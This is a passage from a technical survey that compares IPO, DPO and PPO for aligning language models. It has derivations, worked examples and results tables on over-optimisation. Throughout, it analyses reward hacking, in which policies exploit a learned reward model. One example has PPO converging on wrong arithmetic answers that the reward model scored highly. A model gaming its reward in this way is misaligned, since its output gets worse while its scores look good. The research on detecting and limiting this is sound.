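$$\mathbb{E}(h\,I) = \mathbb{E}\big(u(y)\,p(y\succ\mu)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(u(y')\,(1-p(y'\succ\mu))\big) = \mathbb{E}\big(u(y)\,(2p(y\succ\mu)-1)\big)$$

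The version with win probabilities gives the same result, because the average of p(y ≻ μ) over μ is ½. The proof holds only if both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't the case in a dataset that pairs one model's responses with another's.

Each labelled pair supplies two terms, one for each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β. With the other response first, the label is 0 and so is the target. Averaging the two terms gives

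$$\tfrac12\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2 + \tfrac12 h^2 = \left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training pushes the odds of the preferred response towards about 148 times their value under the reference policy. If h overshoots the target, the loss pulls it back, which DPO's loss never does.

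*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the DPO and IPO losses from reward modelling. Replacing the reward difference with βh turns a reward model's usual logistic loss into DPO's loss, and a squared loss into IPO's. A reward model trained with the squared loss would learn p(y ≻ μ), up to a shift and rescaling. IPO's exact solution is therefore also the solution of two-stage RLHF with that reward model.

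Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that IPO aims for βh = ½ on every pair, whether the preferred response is far better or barely better. The drawback is that, compared with matching the true reward gap, this uniform target weakens the signal from obvious pairs and strengthens it on close ones. Conflicting labels reduce the second effect. If a preference is really 52% to 48%, similar pairs will often have opposite labels, and their effects on training largely cancel.

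The loss also controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that each response's own probability can still move far from its reference value. If both responses in a pair become 100 times less likely, h and the loss on that pair stay the same. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may not be in the data.

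### Two responses

Take two responses with equal probability under the reference policy, and opponents from the same distribution. If labellers always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives it a probability of σ(1/(2β)). The table compares this with DPO, and adds a case in which the data show a preference of exactly 80%:

| β | IPO, certain preference | DPO, certain preference | IPO, 80% preference | DPO, 80% preference |
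|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.999999 |

When DPO has enough labels to show that one response is preferred 80% of the time, β controls how far its optimum moves from the reference policy. With only one label, the preference looks certain, and DPO's optimum is extreme whatever the value of β. IPO's optimum is moderate in both cases at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 IPO also produces the preferred response almost every time.

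### Responses A, B and C again

Bounded rewards limit how hard the policy pursues a preference, but they don't correct a wrong one. In the earlier three-response example, A was good, B and C were bad, and the reward model greatly overrated the rare response C. Suppose the labels share that error: labellers always choose C over A and B, and A over B. With opponents from the reference policy, the win probabilities are 0.749 for A, 0.250 for B and 0.9995 for C. IPO's exact optimum is then:

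| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.000 | 0.230 | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.894 | 5.91 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.25, IPO's expected quality is 0.88, compared with 0.14 for the RLHF objective with scores of 1, 0 and 3. DPO's exact optimum on these unanimous labels always produces C, so its quality is zero at every β.

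IPO does better because it measures C's lead in win probabilities instead of reward scores. C leads A by 2 points in reward score, twice A's lead over B, but by only 0.25 in win probability, half of A's lead over B. The policy can therefore learn to avoid B well before C becomes a problem. C already wins almost every comparison, so even a score of 30 instead of 3 would not increase its advantage under IPO. IPO's quality peaks at 0.97, with β at about 0.11, while the RLHF objective's peaks at 0.81.

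Some of that improvement comes from assuming unanimous labels. If labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, they would choose C over A 88% of the time and A over B 73% of the time. IPO's highest quality would then be 0.88, still better than 0.81.

IPO delays the collapse until β is smaller, but doesn't prevent it. C becomes as likely as A at β ≈ 0.32 under the RLHF objective and at β ≈ 0.04 under IPO, and quality then falls just as badly. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with resolving over-optimisation in DPO, arguing that bounded preferences can't dominate the KL term as an unbounded reward can. This argument holds for infinite rewards at a fixed, moderate β. But when β is small, even a bounded reward can outweigh the KL penalty, and a policy that follows wrong labels more closely gets worse.

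### Who the opponents are

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a response's win probability depends on which opponents it is compared with. In the example, if nearly all opponents were B, then A and C would both win nearly every time, and IPO's objective would give C almost no advantage. If nearly all opponents were A, C's lead would double to 0.5, and C would catch up with A at β ≈ 0.08 instead of 0.04. IPO can therefore produce different policies with the same labellers and the same β, depending on which responses the developers sampled.

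*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed choice of opponents guarantees that IPO will rank a response first when it beats every other response. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y always beats Z. If all three are equally common opponents, X has an average win probability of 0.51 and Y has 0.66, because Y always beats Z and loses only narrowly to X. IPO therefore favours Y.

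Such reversals can't happen if preferences get steadily stronger as the gap in rank widens, as they do under Bradley-Terry. IPO then keeps responses in the right order whichever opponents they are compared with, although the size of the differences between them still varies. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the preferences, sampling better responses more often makes the policy concentrate more on the best ones. This matters when developers collect new pairs from an improving policy, because the opponents improve too.

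### Equal β is not equal pressure

Comparing PPO, DPO and IPO at the same β can be misleading, because β weighs the KL penalty against rewards on different scales. IPO's reward never varies by more than 1, whereas a reward model's scores may vary by 10 points or more. Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect on the RLHF optimum as dividing β by 10.

Even when preferences are near 50%, the log-odds rise four times as fast as the probability. If the two responses are equally common, IPO then needs a β about a quarter as large as DPO's to produce the same policy. For a 99% preference, it needs a β less than a ninth as large, and for a certain preference, no positive β makes IPO match DPO.

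Researchers also define β differently. Tang and colleagues' squared loss has a target of 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so the same β sets twice the margin. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger value means a weaker penalty. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the best β varied considerably between losses, but the losses performed similarly on summarisation once β was tuned.

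If IPO looks more stable than PPO at β = 0.1, that may only be because IPO's objective pushed the policy to change less. A fair comparison therefore also has to tune β separately for each method.

### What the original experiments tested

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which the policy chooses from a short list of actions instead of generating text. The main experiments used three actions, a reference policy that chose each action with equal probability, and a trained policy with one adjustable number per action. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

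In one dataset, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, with one label for each pair. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β, while IPO's exact solution assigns a probability of 0.45 to a at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is h = 5 for all three pairs. These targets conflict, because if a leads b by 5 and b leads c by 5, a must lead c by 10. The least-squares compromise is 3.3 for a over b, 3.3 for b over c and 6.7 for a over c.

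They report a similar contrast for actions that never won a comparison. DPO removed these actions at every β, while IPO reduced their probability gradually as β fell. Such actions are common with language models, because most responses appear in the data at most once.

Another example had four actions and some circular preferences. At β = 0.1, IPO chose an action that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO reportedly chose one that beat one of the others 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. The logistic loss alone doesn't explain this choice, because if every pair is equally common, DPO's exact solution ranks actions by average win rate, as IPO's does. The difference may have come from how often each pair appeared in training, or from incomplete optimisation.

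None of these experiments included PPO or a learned reward model. They show that IPO's β keeps working on small sets of unanimous labels, where DPO's β fails. IPO was designed to fix that failure. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work, so the experiments can't show how IPO behaves when a language model has to generalise to responses it has never seen.

### Can a reward model protect the policy?

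Azar and colleagues also suggest that standard RLHF may be more robust than DPO because of its reward model. In theory, a reward model trained on unanimous labels should learn infinite reward gaps too, but in practice it stops well short of them because developers regularise it and one network has to fit many prompts at once. If it learns a gap of 2 for a pair, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 7.4, whereas DPO's optimum for the same label raises them without limit.

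Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting the reward model regularises the policy, and that DPO loses this protection by leaving the reward model out. They didn't test this explanation, though *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which also applies IPO to fresh samples, repeats it. Underfitting keeps the reward gaps in the training data finite, but it doesn't stop a reward model from overrating an unfamiliar response.

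Fisch and colleagues provide some evidence that an explicit reward model can help even without reinforcement learning. They trained policies offline with a squared loss much like IPO's, but replaced the fixed margin with the difference between two reward-model scores. A more cautious version used several plausible reward models and optimised for the worst case among them. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and significantly better on biased data.

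### PPO with a bounded reward

The opposite combination is also possible: PPO can keep its reward model and maximise win probability instead of the raw score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a method of this kind, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, they took up to ten responses from the reference policy and gave the new response y the reward

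$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y_m)\big)$$

where M is the number of reference responses y_m. If the reward model's scores fit the Bradley-Terry model, this is an estimate of p(y ≻ π_ref), the same reward as in IPO's objective. A response that scores 5 points above the reference responses earns 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above them earns 0.99995. The policy gains almost nothing from pushing an already high score higher.

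They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass over the prompts. A language model then compared its answers with those of the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for length:

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
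| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Win probability (PAR) | 70.8% |

When the raw score was used as the reward, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate on test prompts fell, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. Using win probability as the reward prevented this while keeping the reward model and fresh samples. Clipping did not prevent it, even though it also limits the reward at any given moment, perhaps because the limits rise with the average score.

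The comparison overstates the benefit of a bounded reward. The team used a KL coefficient of only 0.005, which restrains a raw score much less than it restrains a reward between 0 and 1. In a separate test without PAR, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A well-tuned penalty on the raw score might therefore have closed much of the gap. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improved the best checkpoint. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

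Unstable training also caused some of the failures. Large rewards make PPO's value model harder to train, and in runs with two larger models, the policy trained on the raw score eventually lost both proxy reward and win rate. The fall in both indicates instability, because successful exploitation would keep the proxy reward high. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value model. A fourth model showed no collapse even with the raw score.

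## Can IPO over-optimise as well?

Language models trained with IPO can get worse as training continues, because the loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data. In the main experiment, IPO models were less prone to this than DPO models, and the largest IPO model hardly declined. Azar and colleagues, however, concluded that IPO avoids overfitting because its loss always holds the policy near the reference, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* went further, crediting IPO with resolving over-optimisation.

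### Freedom outside the data

IPO's loss controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, not their total probability. Azar and colleagues proved that the loss has a single solution, but only when the responses sampled for comparison include everything the reference policy can produce. An appendix to their paper gives a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, but the preference pairs contain only y₁ and y₂, in equal numbers. The loss is then proportional to

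$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \frac{p(y_1\succ\mu)-p(y_2\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

and y₃ doesn't appear in it. If labellers always prefer y₁ to y₂ and β is 1, any policy that produces y₁ 1.65 times as often as y₂ has the lowest possible loss. Three of the infinitely many solutions are:

| Probability of y₁ | Probability of y₂ | Probability of y₃ | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
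| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

IPO's objective has a unique optimum, but it depends on how often y₃ would beat the other two responses, and the data contain no comparisons with y₃. If y₃ always lost, the optimum would be the policy in the middle row. The policy in the last row has an equally low loss, even though it almost always produces y₃, the worst response in that case. Nearly every response a language model could write is missing from the comparison data, as y₃ is here.

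The bandit experiments in the same paper could hardly have revealed this problem, because each action had its own parameter. Training on y₁ and y₂ would raise one parameter, lower the other by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. In the example above, the probability of y₃ would finish at 0.33, almost where it began. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so an update aimed at one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

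In a 2024 study of direct alignment methods, Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a decision tree. They trained it on three example paths and then on a single preference pair, using DPO, IPO or SLiC. (SLiC uses a hinge loss, which becomes zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin.) All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. With IPO, the probability of both paths in the pair could fall sharply, and the pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Individual runs were noisy, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random seeds in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025) and also found that IPO moved probability to unseen paths.

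Such a shift isn't always harmful. If every response in the data is mediocre, the policy can improve only by producing something else. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best response is missing from the data but shares features with the responses that labellers compared. DPO can then correctly make the best response more likely while making both of the compared responses less likely. Whether the shift helps depends on how the network generalises, which IPO's loss doesn't control.

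### A penalty that needs fresh samples

The loss allows this even though Azar and colleagues derived it from an objective with a KL penalty. The exact optimum of that objective can't have a KL divergence above 1/β, because its reward never varies by more than 1. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats. But KL divergence is an average over responses that the current policy generates, so measuring it requires samples from that policy, and offline IPO only computes probabilities for responses in a fixed dataset.

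Song and colleagues call coverage global if there is a finite limit on the ratio π/π_ref for every policy that training might produce. They prove that without global coverage, some policies minimise IPO's loss exactly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. They prove a similar result for DPO, even when DPO's implied rewards are accurate on the reference policy's responses.

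Song and colleagues prove that, for RLHF with a separate reward model, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β if all scores lie between −R and R. This condition is realistic because developers often clip or normalise scores. RLHF therefore needs good coverage only of policies within that bound, whereas the guarantee for offline methods needs good coverage everywhere. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even a policy with a small KL divergence can make a rare response vastly more likely, so their guarantee for RLHF can also be weak.

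The divergence can be infinite only if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, but a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. The divergence can still be very large. For example, a policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of 200 nats if the reference probability of that response is e^(−200). The proof also shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them.

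Song and colleagues tested a direct remedy on DPO called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs but adds a KL penalty estimated from newly sampled responses, which need no labels. On the Reddit summarisation task, HyPO reduced the divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from 69 to 49 nats and raised its win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. They didn't test the penalty with IPO, but it could be added to IPO's loss in the same way.

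### What happens to real summaries

Rafailov and colleagues ran the main test of whether IPO over-optimises in practice. They applied supervised fine-tuning to open Pythia models from 2023 with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, then trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

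With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO was less prone to the decline and usually ended with a lower divergence at the same β. The 1-billion-parameter models did worst. Under every loss, they moved far from the reference policy and their win rates fell almost at once. With 6.9 billion parameters, IPO controlled the divergence much better and showed little or no over-optimisation.

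IPO's lower divergence at the same β is only weak evidence that IPO is more robust than DPO, because the same β restrains IPO more. IPO's flatter win-rate curve at 6.9 billion parameters is better evidence, but a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could hide a small decline. Rafailov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a Gemma model on dialogue data, but reported results only for DPO and SLiC.

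Gorbatovski and colleagues tested IPO on dialogue data, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. As the researchers lowered β, the average rating rose at first and then fell, while the KL divergence kept growing. IPO can therefore over-optimise on dialogue as well as on summarisation.

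#### How early the decline begins

In the summarisation experiment, most runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data. They then got worse while their divergence kept rising. A developer who trained for the usual full pass and looked only at the final model would have missed the best version.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO, R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, with the win rate in place of the gold reward R. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d. The good fit also doesn't show that performance declines for the same reason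 under IPO and PPO.

Length explains only part of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and its length-adjusted win rates improved. The model still over-optimised, perhaps more than without the correction. In a related test, length predicted DPO's implied rewards best for the smallest models and for runs that stayed closest to the reference policy. Models with little capacity or little freedom to change may rely more on simple features like length.

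### Noticing the decline without a judge

Running a strong judge at every checkpoint is expensive, so a cheaper warning would help, but the most obvious candidates don't work. Rafailov and colleagues checked how often each trained policy had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one on held-out pairs. Among models of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had a clear relationship with the win rate. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that such accuracy doesn't establish that a policy writes better responses, because both responses in a pair can become less likely even as their ratio improves.

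The probability of the preferred responses is more informative, though a higher probability isn't always better. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each. One of their two datasets was UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 62,600 preference pairs. They judged quality by using a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of stronger or similar models.

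The best models gave the preferred responses a middling likelihood, rather than making them as likely as possible and the rejected responses as unlikely as possible. With DPO and IPO, the runs with the largest gaps in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through UltraFeedback. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relationship between likelihood and quality about 25% better than a straight line.

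Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood helps because it makes the model's outputs more varied. But higher likelihood was associated with better answers to factual trivia questions, so the best stopping point depends on what the model is for. They also measure quality with a learned reward model, which may have its own biases.

They propose two warning signs that need no judge. For DPO and IPO, the more useful one is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible, and the one from the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.9. As training lowers this to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If the probability falls further, to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, because the other token now has a probability of 0.9.

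Entropy in the DPO and IPO runs rose and then fell, often peaking when quality did. But outputs across different prompts kept getting more varied after quality started to fall, so tracking that variety alone would not have revealed the decline.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. The model then picks unlikely words more often, which can cause faults such as switching language mid-answer. Shi and colleagues saw this sign when training with the hinge loss, where entropy never began to fall. They suggest stopping training when either sign appears, but they didn't measure how often this rule would stop a run too early or too late.

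### Moving the reference policy

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to delay the decline by updating the reference policy during training. They call this a trust-region method because each stage of training keeps the policy near a recent version of itself. A hard update replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few dozen or few hundred steps. A soft update moves the reference policy's weights part of the way towards the current policy's at every step.

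With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, plain IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Soft updates raised it to 29.5% and hard updates to 28.1%. With the chat version of the model, plain IPO scored 35.6%, compared with 43.6% with soft updates and 42.6% with hard ones. Improvements were much smaller on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat ability, where the base model's score rose from 17.8% to 19.4% with soft updates and 21.1% with hard ones.

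These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage. The scores for plain IPO came from an earlier paper with the same set-up, and the 29.5% was the best result in a sweep of settings scored on AlpacaEval itself. When the soft update moved only a tenth of the way at each step, the score was 15.1%.

The summarisation results were mixed. GPT-4 compared Pythia models trained with and without the updates on 500 posts:

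| Policy size | Type of update | Trust-region IPO preferred | Plain IPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | hard | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| 6.9B | hard | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| 12B | hard | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 2.8B | soft | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| 6.9B | soft | 39.2% | 48.2% |
| 12B | soft | 39.4% | 48.4% |

With 500 posts, a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to chance. Hard updates therefore clearly helped the two larger models, and soft updates seem to have harmed them. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the update settings using DPO on the smallest model, so different soft-update settings might have done better.

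Quality at equal KL divergence is more relevant evidence of over-optimisation. The dialogue experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter model measured each policy's KL divergence from the original supervised model. Close to that model, plain and trust-region IPO had similar ratings. Further away, plain IPO's ratings declined, while trust-region IPO's kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. Lowering β in plain IPO didn't give the same quality.

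It isn't clear why the updates help. In theory, hard updates only weaken the penalty, as reference resets do in RLHF. If training reached IPO's target in each round, k rounds would have the same effect as plain IPO with β divided by k.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens as training proceeds, which makes it hard for the policy to recover once probability has moved to unseen responses, and that updating the reference policy restores the slope. Their derivation supports this less well for IPO than for DPO, because one part of the curvature of IPO's loss need not shrink. They also found large gains from updating DPO's reference policy, but Ackermann and colleagues found that resets barely changed DPO's results. The benefit may therefore depend on the model and task.

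### Repeated rounds

Developers often run IPO several times, collecting new preference pairs from the latest policy and sometimes updating the reference policy too. Chen and colleagues analysed what happens over many such rounds. Let m be the weight of the current policy π_t in the next reference policy, and s the share of comparison responses that come from π_t instead of a fixed source μ₀. If training finds IPO's exact optimum every time, the next policy is

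$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{m}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-m}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu_t)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mu_t = s\,\pi_t + (1-s)\,\mu_0$$

If two responses start out equally likely and labellers prefer one of them 80% of the time, the preferred response's win probability is 0.3 higher than the other's, whichever of the two they are compared with. With β = 1 and a fixed reference policy (m = 0), the preferred response has a probability of 57% after every round. If the reference is always the latest policy (m = 1), each round adds 0.3 to its log-odds, so its probability is 95% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty. With m = 0.9, its probability levels off at 95%.

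When m is 1, β therefore controls only how fast the policy reaches the extreme, so IPO loses its main advantage over DPO. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually collapses onto a single response whenever preferences get steadily stronger as the gap in rank widens. If m is below 1, the policy never collapses completely, but it becomes more concentrated as s/(β(1 − m)) grows.

Collapse is worse when the labels are wrong. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, labellers always chose C, which was bad but rare. With a fixed reference policy and β = 0.25, IPO's optimum produced C only 0.5% of the time. If the reference were fully updated after each round, but opponents were still drawn from the original policy, C would become more common than A in the seventh round.

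Preferences that form a cycle cause a different problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the current policy slightly favours A, fresh samples contain more of A, so C wins more often and the next policy favours C. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy keeps oscillating instead of settling at equal probabilities if

$$m^2 + \frac{a^2 s^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

where a is how far the win rate exceeds one half, or 0.3 here. With a fixed reference policy, β = 0.1 and only fresh samples, the left-hand side is 3, so the policy oscillates. If half the samples come from a fixed, uniform source, it is 0.75, and small departures from equality die out. Developers can therefore make repeated IPO more stable by keeping some older data, using a larger β, or retaining part of the original reference policy.

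Chen and colleagues checked these results in simulations based on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. They built 4,924 sets of four responses with consistent rankings and 118 with cycles, then applied the formula for 3,000 rounds. Larger values of m or s/β generally produced more concentrated policies in the consistent sets and stronger oscillation in the cyclic ones. The simulations don't show how common cycles are, because the team compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can create cycles by itself. The simulations also didn't train any language models, so they leave out the shift of probability to unseen responses that makes a single round of IPO over-optimise.

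## What did experiments that ran both PPO and IPO find?

PPO and IPO can both over-optimise, but few studies have trained them on the same task, and the two most direct comparisons had mixed results. In one, on arithmetic puzzles, PPO with a learned reward model eventually fell below its starting accuracy, while IPO stayed stable. In the other, on written answers, IPO did better at summarising and PPO probably did better at conversation. Neither study shows which method resists over-optimisation better, because IPO had several advantages in the first and the second ranked only finished models.

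### Arithmetic puzzles

In the 24 puzzle, players combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generalised it to N numbers, each from 1 to 13, and a target K. For 2, 3, 4 and 6 with a target of 24, one correct answer is 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24. A program can check any answer, so the experiment has an exact gold reward. It is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for valid arithmetic that misses the target, and 0 for anything else.

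They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, first on the format and the arithmetic, then on solved puzzles. The puzzles had three or four numbers and one of five targets. They held back two types: three numbers that make 18, and four that make 27. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 43.5% of unseen puzzles of the familiar types, but only 8.8% of the held-back types.

The reward model's training data consisted of ten answers from the fine-tuned model to each training puzzle, with rewards from the checker. To test the reward model, the team sampled several answers to each puzzle and let either the reward model or the checker choose the best one:

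| Puzzles | Answers sampled | Accuracy when the reward model chooses | Accuracy when the checker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 5 | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| New puzzles, familiar types | 5 | 60% | 61.9% |
| Held-back types | 5 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Held-back types | 20 | 12.7% | 26.9% |

The checker finds a correct answer whenever there is one among the sampled answers. The reward model did almost as well on familiar puzzle types. On the held-back types, when at least one of 5 sampled answers was correct, it found a correct one for 73% of puzzles. With 20 sampled answers, that fell to 47%. A larger sample contains more wrong answers that the reward model might overrate, as in the riddle about the sponge.

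#### PPO with a true and a learned reward

When the checker supplied the reward, PPO kept improving on both familiar and held-out types throughout training. When the reward model supplied it, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below that of the fine-tuned model. Neither run had a KL penalty, and the run with the checker's reward used a learning rate ten times higher. The decline therefore came from the learned reward, not from moving far from the reference policy in itself.

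The reward model's good results on familiar puzzles did not predict this, because all the answers in that test came from the fine-tuned model. PPO then produced kinds of answers that the reward model had not been trained on. In one printed example, the policy had to make 24 from 3, 7, 4 and 2, and answered 3×7=21, 4−2=2, 21+2=23. The reward model scored this wrong answer 4.20 and a correct answer to another puzzle 6.03. Scores for different puzzles aren't strictly comparable, but these separate right from wrong much less clearly than the checker does. Late in training, the policy tended to settle on wrong answers with moderate to high scores.

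That example comes from a run restrained only by PPO's own clipping, in which accuracy soon dropped to zero. Zhang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but a strong one stopped the policy from learning and a weak one didn't prevent the decline. For the main run with the reward model, they restricted the vocabulary instead. At each position, they took the smallest set of tokens that covered 95% of the probability under the fine-tuned model. If any token in an answer fell outside its set, the answer received a reward of −40.

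This restriction delayed the decline, but it is loose. It can allow a token with a 10% probability under the fine-tuned model, and the policy may then use that token every time. A policy that always wrote the same sequence of 20 such tokens would have a KL divergence of 20 × log 10, or about 46 nats, without any penalty. The method resembles BSPO, but it tests tokens against the fine-tuned model instead of the reward model's training data.

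#### IPO on the same puzzles

The team built 86,000 preference pairs for IPO and DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer was a correct solution from the fine-tuning data, and the rejected answer was a wrong one from the fine-tuned model. DPO needed a large β to train stably and avoid overfitting. IPO improved on the fine-tuned model for familiar puzzle types at every β they tried, and its results varied little with β. This agrees with the theory, because the labels were unanimous.

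The paper contradicts itself about the held-back puzzle types. According to its text, IPO was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on these too, but according to the caption of the relevant figure, neither DPO nor IPO improved generalisation. The conclusion also describes both methods' generalisation as limited. IPO's gain on these puzzles was therefore probably small, if there was one.

#### Why the comparison favours IPO

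IPO learned only from pairs in which the preferred answer was certainly correct. The reward model's labels were equally accurate, but PPO also relied on the model's scores for millions of new answers that nobody had checked. Training IPO on pairs labelled by the same reward model would have exposed it to some of the same errors, but the team didn't try this.

IPO also trained for far fewer updates. It made two passes over 86,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is about 1,340 updates. PPO generated 2.56 million answers and learned from them in batches of 512, which is 5,000 updates, and its decline began at around 2,500. The two kinds of update aren't equivalent, so we can't compare these numbers exactly. But a short IPO run with no late decline doesn't show that a longer one would also be stable.

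The two methods also had different restraints, as the team tested IPO at several values of β but ran PPO with the vocabulary restriction and a bonus for varied output to encourage exploration. PPO had none of the ensembles or reward adjustments that reduced over-optimisation in other experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that PPO can exploit a learned reward model even on a simple task, but much weaker evidence that IPO's loss would have prevented the problem.

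### Summaries and conversations

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison at Google. They tested seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, starting from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. One task was summarising Reddit posts. The other used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people compare two replies from an AI assistant.

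For each algorithm, they varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one further setting, with three values of each. They chose the most promising runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of how much wording a text shares with a reference text. Finally, a judge compared the chosen models' answers to 200 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model:

| Judge | Task | IPO | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
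|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Summarisation | 69% | 58% | 69% | 75% |
| 7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 51% | 59% | 69% | 68% |
| 2B | Summarisation | 66% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| 2B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 48% | 57% | 67% | 63% |

IPO did better than PPO on summarisation and worse on conversation with every judge used. On conversation, IPO performed about as well as the starting model.

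#### How certain are these results?

A win rate w measured on n prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

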